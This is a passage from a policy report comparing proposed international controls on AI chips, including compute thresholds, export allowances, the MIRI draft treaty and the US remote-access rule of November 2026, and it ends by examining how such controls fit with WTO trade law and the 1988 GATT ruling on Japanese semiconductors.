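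Belfield thinks the agreement needs only a few active participants: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He compares chips with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers. Few ordinary buyers would notice the agreement, because it covers only about one in 400,000 chips.

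Belfield also lists several drawbacks. Countries refused chips would have more reason to smuggle them, develop algorithms that need fewer of them, or build their own supply chains. The agreement could seem as unfair as the NPT, which lets some countries have nuclear weapons but not others. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions, and China might see the agreement as hostile. He answers that existing export controls already shut China out, and that his agreement would give it a way to regain access.

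The offer to China is weaker than it sounds, because Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China. China would have to satisfy inspectors from an organisation in which it had no vote. In the nuclear case, by contrast, the Soviet Union helped write the NPT and belonged to the IAEA from the start.

A country could also comply until its chips arrived and then stop. Belfield thinks this would gain it little, because AI chips are hard to stockpile and go out of date in "years or even months". Years seems more accurate, since Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024 and American officials still thought it powerful enough in 2026 to limit sales to China. A country that had imported 100,000 chips could keep training models on them long after it lost its certification, though it would fall behind countries still buying new ones.

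The agency would also take time to build. The IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, at least 13 years after its founding. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades. He suggests starting with a register of chips, for which reports from six companies would be enough.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

A Secure Chips Agreement would still let compliant countries train ever larger models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop that everywhere, including in the United States. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft treaty limits training compute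 directly:

| Operations in a training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run beforehand, and developers may use only approved methods |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |

Developers also could not use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. This limit matters because anyone can download some of the strongest existing models and try to improve them.

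To make these limits enforceable, members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At half their top 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed would pass 10^24 on the third day.

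The treaty's upper limit on training compute is lower than what developers have already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a larger successor. The limit is deliberately low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

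Members could sell AI chips to one another with 14 days' notice and would normally get approval. They would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell chipmaking equipment, even to another member, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members would normally be refused. Members would also need permission to sell non-members other chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which would affect many ordinary electronics. The loss of supply would give outsiders a reason to join, as with the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties.

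The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would lapse unless the council approved it. A deadlock would therefore restore the old threshold. If algorithms were improving quickly, either government could weaken the treaty just by refusing to lower the threshold.

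A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Smaller countries might accept these terms, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to give up their chip industries in order to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT.

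A large advantage of the draft over the other options is that China would help run the agreement instead of being its target, so it would have less reason to undermine it. But neither government currently wants such a treaty. The MIRI researchers accept this and describe smaller steps that could lead to one. Their case depends mostly on the size of the danger. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty's drawbacks, which include slower progress in useful AI and the end of the American lead. A government that puts the chance at one in 10,000 would probably disagree.

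### Sales with a charge and conditions

The American terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, in force since January 2026, combine a volume limit with a 25 per cent charge. Most of the conditions protect American buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule requires exporters to show that their sales to China will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. Chinese buyers must also screen their own users.

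The easier terms apply only to chips that go from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still start from a presumption of refusal if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, or if a seller wants to re-export them to China from another country. The laboratory tests also help the government collect its tariff, because they take place in the United States and chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first.

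The 25% charge on H200 sales to China does little by itself to limit China's computing power. Suppose an H200 costs $30,000, so the charge adds $7,500, and Chinese buyers would pay up to $45,000. They will buy as many chips as before, and the charge only moves money from them or Nvidia to the US Treasury. It reduces sales only if it raises the price above what some buyers will pay.

The volume limit, half of what American customers have received, does more to restrict exports, but it is still generous. Tang and Tran estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s. That is nearly 20 times the allowance that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given India for three years. The limit also rises with every H200 sold to an American customer.

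Conditional sales suit a government that wants to keep a rival dependent on its products while holding back the best ones. They also give that government information about customers and volumes, which applicants must report. But they give it a financial interest in selling more, since a million chips would bring it $7.5 billion at the assumed price. The buyer's government can also reject the deal, as Beijing partly did with the H200.

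If only one supplier in a group collected the charge, the others would give up sales without sharing the revenue. Participants could pool the revenue and use it to compensate companies that lose business, which would give reluctant suppliers a reason to join. But they would have to agree on one price for access, and a supplier that needed sales more than the others would want to lower it.

### Cutting or stopping production

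A limit on production affects every buyer, so governments do not have to decide which countries to trust. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that chip-producing countries agree on a total output of high-performance chips and divide it into national quotas. Each manufacturer would need a licence to produce more than a set amount. They cite as examples the United States' yearly production quotas for controlled drugs and OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates output.

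Neither comparison is very encouraging. The American government can enforce drug quotas because the manufacturers are subject to its laws. OPEC has to rely on its members to comply, and they have often produced more than they promised. Chipmakers would face a similar temptation, because a quota raises prices and makes each extra chip more profitable. When Japan cut production in 1987, a capable producer outside the arrangement gained the most from the higher prices.

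The MIRI draft would stop production only at factories that inspectors could not monitor. Scher and colleagues also consider a complete ban on new AI chips, in case monitoring and controls on smuggling turn out to be impossible. Under a ban, inspectors would still have to visit chip factories to confirm that they were not making AI chips. The ban would also prevent all the harmless uses of new AI chips, which is why the MIRI researchers prefer monitoring.

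A ban would act slowly because the existing chips would still work. Suppose a fifth of them wear out each year. After three years, 51 per cent of the world's AI computing power would remain. If developers meanwhile learned to train the same model with a third of the operations each year, the remaining chips could do the work of almost 14 times the original stock:

0.8^3 × 3^3 ≈ 13.8.

Governments that wanted to stop large training runs soon would therefore have to control existing chips as well. The main benefit of ending production comes later. Scher and colleagues think that if countries dismantled both their chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give the others far more time to react than if large clusters still existed.

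### Participants, burdens and withdrawal compared

| Option | Participants needed | Burden on ordinary users | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list with national licences | Main suppliers of chips and equipment | Low, since most products need no licence | Easy: a government changes its licensing policy |
| Allowance per country | Main suppliers, with a joint count of deliveries | Moderate: buyers in capped countries may have to wait | Easy for a supplier, unless the agreement requires notice |
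| Chips in return for safeguards | About five supplier countries and an agency to judge buyers | Low, apart from large AI developers and data centres | Easy for a buyer, which keeps its old chips but gets no new ones |
| MIRI treaty draft | The United States and China, then almost every country | High: no larger models, restricted research and fewer chips for non-members | Hard: 12 months' notice and loss of large clusters |
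| Sales with a charge and conditions | One supplier, if buyers have no good alternative | Low outside the buying country | Easy for both seller and buyer |
| Halt to production | Every country that can make AI chips | High: computing power becomes scarcer for everyone | Slow, if countries have dismantled their factories |

The options that need few participants are generally also easy to leave. How easy depends partly on their design, since a shared list could require a government to give a year's notice before relaxing its rules. But countries will be more reluctant to join an agreement that is harder to leave.

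For suppliers whose main aim is to stay ahead of China, a shared list with a joint count of licensed chips looks like the best start. It uses existing agencies, reveals large purchases split among several sellers, and could later support allowances or safeguards. It would not address the risk that a participant trains a dangerous model. Only the MIRI draft is meant to address that risk directly, and it would require far more of every participant.

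### Whether better algorithms and Chinese chips erode the limits

All these proposals face the objection that limits on chips become less effective over time. Chatham House argued in April 2026 that progress in algorithms and China's production of its own chips weaken export controls. DeepSeek-V3 supports the point about algorithms. Released 21 months after the original GPT-4, it matched or beat that model on most standard tests. It took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about 15% of Belfield's figure of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. DeepSeek said it had used H800s, the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the first American controls.

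The reduction is close to the long-run trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which compounds to a factor of 6.8 over 21 months (3^1.75). Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, brought a roughly sevenfold gain, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

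The usual reply is that whoever has more computing power can use the better algorithms too, and so stays ahead. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made this argument in 2023. They distinguished access, which spreads as a given capability becomes cheaper, from frontier performance, which the developers with the most computing power usually reach first.

The reply is right about the order but says nothing about the size of the lead. Suppose one country has ten times the computing power of another and both can use the same algorithms. Call the number of operations, adjusted for better algorithms, effective compute. If it grows at the same rate in both countries, then

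lag in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute).

A tenfold advantage in computing power puts the stronger country only a short time ahead. If only the algorithms improve, by a factor of three a year, the weaker country is log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years, behind. If both countries also quadruple their computing power each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 a year, and the lag shrinks to about 11 months. If the weaker country then builds enough chips to halve the gap, from tenfold to fivefold, the lag falls to about eight months.

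These figures are illustrative and leave out important factors such as data, talent and theft. They fit Scher and colleagues' 2025 judgement that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead of that length might matter a great deal in a military crisis or if AI began to speed up AI research, but it would matter less if the aim were to deny a rival a particular capability permanently.

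More chips also let a country run more copies of a finished model, answer more users and do more experiments, and this advantage remains after a rival trains a comparable model. Belfield's point about stockpiling also supports the reply, since a country cut off from new chips has to run older ones that do less work for the same electricity. In 2024 he thought China was years, if not decades, from replacing foreign chips. Huawei's output has since made "decades" look doubtful for chips of moderate quality, though Chinese factories still can't buy the machines that make the best ones.

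The reply does not work for an agreement that sets the same absolute limit for everyone. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, after four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as a run of 8.1 × 10^25 does now. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers.

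This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods, which the MIRI researchers admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But restricting research is much more intrusive than requiring an export licence, and a trade agreement has no obvious way to enforce it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have experts lower the compute threshold whenever a model reached a given standard with fewer operations. That keeps the written rule up to date, but enforcing it would still require finding ever smaller clusters.

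An agreement on chips alone is therefore better at delaying a capability than at preventing it permanently. The length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve and whether outsiders can build more chips, and negotiators have little control over either. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements, or training spread across many small sites, would make his proposals much less attractive. Participants in any agreement would be sensible to set a review date within two or three years and to decide beforehand what they will do with the time.

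### The American AI Exports Program

The United States is also trying to spread its AI hardware abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program within 90 days. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, servers, data systems, AI models, security and applications for foreign customers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

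The programme aims to get other countries to build on American technology before they turn to Chinese suppliers. It offers chips and financing to countries that choose American products, whereas Belfield would offer chips in return for safeguards. The programme could weaken demand for Huawei's chips and so slow the growth of a rival supply chain. But each package also increases the number of AI chips outside the United States, and an agreement with fixed allowances would limit how many the programme could export.

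The companies must still follow American export controls, and the rule of November 2026 shows how the two policies can fit together. It requires licences for AI chips going to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The exception lets the United States expand abroad while keeping the chips under American companies' control. This arrangement may be hard to defend to Malaysia or Brazil in a negotiation about common rules.

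## Covering rented computing power and onward transfer

Limits on chip exports may not stop a company from using chips that stay abroad. A company in Shanghai that cannot buy H100s, for example, may be able to rent them in Malaysia. It sends its training data there over a network, runs the job and downloads the finished model. No chip enters China, so the parties to an agreement that counted only shipments would record the computing power as Malaysian.

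### How Chinese companies came to rent American chips

US export rules apply to goods, software and technology. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that they did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

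This mattered little until the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of the most advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added around 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Smugglers probably took some of the region's chips on to China, but renting appeared to be legal.

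The bureau first responded in May 2025 by warning suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese firms, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). A red flag obliges a seller to ask more questions but does not forbid the sale.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would add remote access to the activities the bureau may control, alongside exports and re-exports. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). WilmerHale still described it as a proposal on 18 November. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

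### Counting by location, owner or user

An agreement that covers rented chips has to decide which country they count against. Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s. It rents 6,000 to a Chinese developer, 3,000 to an American one and 1,000 to Malaysian universities.

| Method | Malaysia | Singapore | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
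| By owner | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| By user | 1,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Location is the easiest to check, because inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule relied mainly on location. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, computing power approved under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's allowance. But this method would count chips that mostly serve foreigners against Malaysia's limit, and China could use any number of chips abroad without exceeding its own.

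Counting by owner covers Chinese companies that build their own data centres overseas. The United States already requires a licence for AI chips meant for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. But ownership can be hard to determine, because one company may own the building, another the servers, and a third may control who logs in. Counting by owner also misses Chinese companies that rent from American or Singaporean data centre owners.

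Counting chips by user is the right approach if the purpose is to limit what a country's developers can train, but it is also the hardest to verify. An operator's customers can change overnight, and a customer can rent through an intermediary or train a model for someone else. An agreement could therefore apply its limits by user and check them against the number of chips at each location. In the example, the customers' shares add up to the 10,000 chips in the building. If the operator reported customers for only 7,000, inspectors would ask whether the other 3,000 were idle.

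### The American rule of November 2026

The most detailed attempt to count by user is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and effective three days later. It requires a licence to send AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to a significant amount of computing power, set at 12 million TPP. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the embargoed countries include Cambodia and Lebanon as well as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

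Officials decide licence applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal, so a licence is not necessarily hard to get. The rule therefore gives the US government control over large rentals without banning them.

The rule attaches conditions to the chips, and a data centre that breaks those conditions needs a licence even if it has no other connection with the United States. WilmerHale thinks this amounts to regulating a service that foreigners provide, which the bureau had previously said was outside its rules. The bureau had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. A company facing a penalty could cite that request against the bureau.

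The rule also seems to exclude chips that stay in the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within other countries. A Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s in Texas would then avoid a requirement that applies to the same contract in Malaysia. Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act.

### Who counts as a restricted user

A supplier must look beyond the data centre's direct customers, because the rule also covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, this includes computing power for a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to one. A Korean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s and supplies its model to a retailer in Shanghai could therefore bring the data centre it rents from under the rule. This broad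 scope makes it harder for restricted companies to get computing power through an intermediary, but it also covers a lot of ordinary business.

Suppliers have to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether any of them are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies from restricted countries. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by not asking. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier has to resolve its doubts before shipping or risk being treated as if it knew.

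The rule exempts computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The bureau does not consider these systems a comparable threat to national security. The exemption helps online retailers and social media companies, including Chinese ones. To qualify, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and someone has to file a report with the bureau. A cluster that ranks videos by day and trains a chatbot at night does not qualify. Compliance is difficult to check because both jobs can run on the same chips, so an inspector cannot tell what the chips are doing by counting them.

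### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold is equal to about 750 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. If 750 H100s run for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they perform

750 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. By that rule, 2.3 × 10^24 operations are enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, and the Llama 3 model of the same size on about 15 trillion in 2024.

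DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, which 750 H800s could supply in about five months. A Chinese developer could therefore reproduce a leading model of late 2024 without exceeding the threshold. It could not come close to training the largest recent models, because a run of 10^26 operations would take 750 H100s more than ten years. The threshold hardly restricts adapting existing models, which usually takes far less computing power than training new ones.

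The threshold limits how much computing power a company can use at once, but not its total use over time. A customer just below it could keep its chips for a year and perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

Customers might also split their orders between cloud companies. The rule counts capacity at one data centre or across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. If a cloud company connects two sites with 500 H100s each and offers them to a Chinese developer as one cluster, the total is about 15.8 million TPP and the company needs a licence. But if the developer rents 500 H100s from each of four unrelated companies and trains a separate model at each site, it has 2,000 H100s, while each site appears to be below the threshold and each company knows only about its own 500.

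The law firms Katten and Holland & Knight describe the threshold differently. Katten refers to access for "a" restricted company, while Holland & Knight refers to access for restricted companies in the plural. If three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 400 H100s at the same site, none would exceed the threshold, but their combined 1,200 chips would be well above it. A treaty should state whether the threshold applies to each company's chips or to the combined total.

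### Duties that continue after delivery

Most export controls apply when goods are shipped. Under the November rule, however, a data centre in Brazil could install 5,000 H100s for local customers and need a licence two years later to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The owner, operator or other party making the change must apply for the licence, even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

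Data centre operators that provided restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may lose access to future American chips. This gives the United States some power over chips that left its control years ago, but only while the operators still want new ones.

The restrictions also cover chips built into foreign-made products. US export rules often ignore American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value. The November rule removes that allowance for anyone who knows that the product will end up in a restricted data centre. A Taiwanese manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the controls on an H100 by building it into a server.

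The bureau claims that many past rentals were illegal. Since October 2023 the United States has restricted chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and the bureau now says this restriction has always covered cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has advised companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

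On the bureau's reading, the two controls complement each other:

| Data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | More than half of capacity? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 500 | Yes, so the older control applies | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 | No | Yes, so the new control applies |
| 10,000 H100s | 500 | No | No |

Only the last rental falls outside both controls. The bureau's interpretation therefore closes part of the gap for small sites, but the bureau is also telling companies that they broke a rule few of them had understood that way.

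When the United States rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it also dropped the rule's specific control on exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that trains a model below the threshold can download the weights to China, even though it could not have imported the chips.

### Licences for six countries and limits on chip designers

The rule also requires a licence for AI chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no restricted company will use them. It makes an exception for American companies. The rule covers onward transfer within a country, such as a Malaysian data centre selling its old servers to another company in Malaysia. Officials consider how well the country controls its own exports and how closely it works with the bureau on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). The commerce secretary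 may add countries to the list.

To use the exception for American companies, the exporter must report each month the parties involved, their ultimate parents, the chips' destination, and the chips' model, total processing performance (TPP) and quantity. Holland & Knight also lists a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates, where chips need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved parties.

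A Chinese company might also avoid the controls by designing its own chip and having a factory in Taiwan or South Korea make it, perhaps through a subsidiary in Singapore. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show that it isn't. The rule removes two ways of showing that when the designer comes from the five countries or from certain others, including China. It also requires a licence to transfer restricted chips to any destination if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised".

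This part of the rule also affects friendly countries such as Israel, a founding member of Pax Silica. Designers headquartered there cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approved status face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

### How host countries, China and industry have responded

Malaysia had begun to tighten its own oversight before the American rule came out. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI. Comparing the two figures could help find unreported chips. A thousand H100s in servers draw roughly 1.3 megawatts before cooling, so a site that reports a thousand chips and draws 5 megawatts may have many more. But the disclosures cover only how much computing power each site has, and would not show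 whether a Malaysian university or ByteDance is using it.

Since July 2025 Malaysia has also required a permit for the export or transit of American AI chips. This helps against smuggling but does not restrict the renting of computing power. Malaysia has earned a lot from building data centres for foreign customers, so its government has more reason to stop chips leaving the country than to turn away customers who rent them there.

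Singapore's government said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take account of them and would not tolerate attempts to evade them through Singapore. It does enforce controls that several countries have agreed on. This difference is a good argument for a treaty, because Singapore could enforce shared limits as its own law instead of helping to apply an American rule that names Singapore as a risk.

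China has threatened countermeasures against the rule, and Chinese developers could move some work to Huawei chips, at home or abroad. The American rule applies to American technology, so it gives Washington little control over a foreign data centre built without that technology. The United States has warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere may break its export rules, but a Chinese company already cut off from American chips has less to lose by ignoring the warning.

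The immediate issue for industry is how much companies must find out about their customers' customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether their sites count as linked and whether to keep restricted customers' computing power separate. Separate clusters would make compliance easier but would leave more chips idle when one group of customers has little work. The firm also lists the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key subjects for public comment, which the bureau is accepting until 19 January 2027.

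### What a treaty clause would need

Under a unilateral US rule, exporters and data centres report to Washington, which does not have to share the reports with other governments, such as Malaysia's. A treaty clause would need reciprocal reporting, so each member would have to declare the chips on its territory and their largest foreign users, including users in the United States.

Pooled reports would also reveal orders split across countries. If a developer rents 600 H100s in each of Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, every site is below the threshold of 12 million TPP, but a joint register would show 1,800 chips, or about 28.5 million TPP. Members could then apply the threshold to each customer's total across all member countries. Operators will not want rivals to see their customer lists, so it would make sense to report only customers above a lower level, perhaps 1 million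 TPP (about 63 H100s), and to send the names to a secretariat instead of to every government.

The totals would mean little without a common ownership test. A developer with headquarters in Singapore, for example, might have Chinese founders who hold 40 per cent of the shares and 60 per cent of the votes. It would count as Chinese under a test based on votes, but not under one based on headquarters or majority shareholding. If each member used its own test, the developer could be free to rent in one country and restricted in another. American law does not settle the matter, because the threshold depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the required customer checks also cover control. A treaty could define control as more than half of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board, and provide a procedure for deciding disputed cases. It would also have to specify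 how soon a company's nationality changes after it moves its headquarters.

If China joined, the clause could not single out Chinese users. Members could instead require approval for any customer above the threshold, whatever its nationality, and hold the customer's home government responsible for what the customer does. That would suit an agreement that limits everyone's training runs, but not one meant to preserve an American lead.

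Host countries would want something in return, because they would lose customers. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company at 2 dollars an hour each. If it loses that contract, it loses about 175 million dollars a year, and it may not find other tenants quickly. The American rule includes no compensation for hosts, and countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system.

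A fair bargain would start by treating local operators like American ones, so a Malaysian company that checks its customers and reports every month should receive chips on the same terms as an American company operating in Malaysia. Host countries could also ask for existing contracts to run for a year or two instead of 90 days, and for a share of computing time for their own researchers. In exchange, they would check operators' reports, control resale and require a new licence whenever a chip changes owner. They could enforce these rules under their own laws for every AI chip on their territory, including Huawei's.

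## Fitting the agreement to trade law

Nearly all the countries that make or house AI chips belong to the WTO, so an agreement on chips has to be consistent with their existing commitments there. Tariff cuts fit easily because they give other members more than those commitments require, but export limits need a legal justification because they take away something other members are entitled to.

### Why tariff cuts need no outside consent

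A WTO member may lower its own tariff ceilings without anyone's permission. Under the WTO's 1996 declaration on IT products, each participant in the ITA showed the others its planned cuts, and they approved the plans by consensus. Each participant then submitted its cuts as a change to its own schedule, under a 1980 procedure. Other members have three months to object, but only on the ground that the draft records the change incorrectly. Brazil, which stayed outside the ITA, could have pointed out a wrong customs code in Canada's draft but could not have stopped Canada from removing the duty.

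The United States now objects to this design. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), a paper for other WTO members, it complained that agreements like the ITA create "a serious free-rider problem" and breed distrust. It prefers closed agreements, which benefit only their parties but need every WTO member's consent. The United States, the largest designer of AI chips, may therefore reject the ITA's design, even though it is the simplest legal route to a third ITA.

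### The rules an export limit would break

The WTO's rules on goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI bars members from restricting exports to one another through quotas, export licences or other measures. Article I contains the MFN rule, which covers exports as well as imports.

Suppose Taiwan and South Korea agree to sell India no more than 50,000 AI chips a year but to sell Japan as many as it wants. The limit breaches Article XI, and treating India and Japan differently breaches Article I. Giving Japan the same limit would end the discrimination, but the limit would still breach Article XI. A shared control list has the same problem as a quota, because listed chips need an export licence, and a licence that officials may refuse is also a restriction.

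Export taxes and production caps are easier to defend. Article XI does not cover export taxes, so a government may charge 25 per cent on every AI chip that leaves the country. Article I requires the same rate for every destination, however, so the government may not charge 25 per cent on chips for China and nothing on chips for Japan. An equal tax would hurt allies as much as rivals, and the US Constitution forbids export taxes. A production cap is easier to defend if the government does not steer the remaining chips to domestic buyers, because Article XI concerns trade and not output.

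Article XI also allows temporary export limits to relieve a critical shortage of an essential product. A government might use this to reserve chips for its own hospitals for a few months, but not to keep them from another country indefinitely.

### The 1988 ruling on Japanese chips

Governments might try to avoid these rules by asking companies to limit sales voluntarily. Japan tried this under its 1986 semiconductor arrangement with the United States. Japan had promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost in other countries, and the European Economic Community complained that this limited supply and raised prices for European buyers. Singapore supported the complaint, reporting that the price of a memory chip had risen from $1.80 to $2.70 and that some deliveries took three months instead of four to six weeks.

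The panel's report, GATT's *Japan* (1988), describes how the system worked. The trade ministry, MITI, asked companies not to export below their own costs. Exporters had to report their prices before shipment, and those who didn't risked a fine or up to six months in prison. MITI compared the prices with each producer's costs and published quarterly forecasts of demand, which it urged producers to follow. In January 1987 it also began requiring licences for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, down from 1 million. Licence applications almost doubled, and some took months.

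Japan replied that its requests were not binding and that it had never refused a licence because of price. It argued that companies had limited their exports in their own interest and that Article XI does not cover private decisions. The panel noted that Article XI refers to "measures", not only to laws. It asked whether companies had enough reason to comply with the requests, and whether the restriction depended essentially on what the government did.

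The panel ruled against Japan on both points. Companies knew that Japan had made a promise to the United States and that MITI could identify anyone who broke it. Some had kept selling below cost until MITI tightened the system in early 1987, so the restriction depended on the government. Japan had also given the United States a different account of its actions, telling it in April 1987 about "recently-ordered production cut-backs". The panel concluded that the system differed from formal export controls only in form.

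The delays were a separate breach. An earlier panel had accepted that an import licence issued within five working days was automatic and therefore not a restriction. The GATT panel applied the same standard to exports and found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences restricted trade, even if every applicant eventually got a licence. It did not rule on whether Japan had also breached Article I by monitoring sales to some countries and not others, because it had already found the measures illegal under Article XI.

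GATT members adopted the report on 4 May 1988 (Raghavan 1988, *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*). In March 1989, Japan announced that it would collect price information only after chips had been exported (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). The ruling thus ended price checks before shipment, but the arrangement itself continued.

An informal chip agreement could face the same complaint. If several governments privately asked Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung not to supply certain buyers, and the companies expected trouble if they refused, a panel could treat the requests as an export restriction. An agreement might offer developing countries a 30-day limit on licence decisions, which would be quicker than MITI was but much slower than five working days.

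The European Community did not ask the panel to examine Japan's CoCom controls on the same chips. Nearly all its member states belonged to CoCom. Export limits can last a long time if the countries able to complain support them.

### What counts as a security interest

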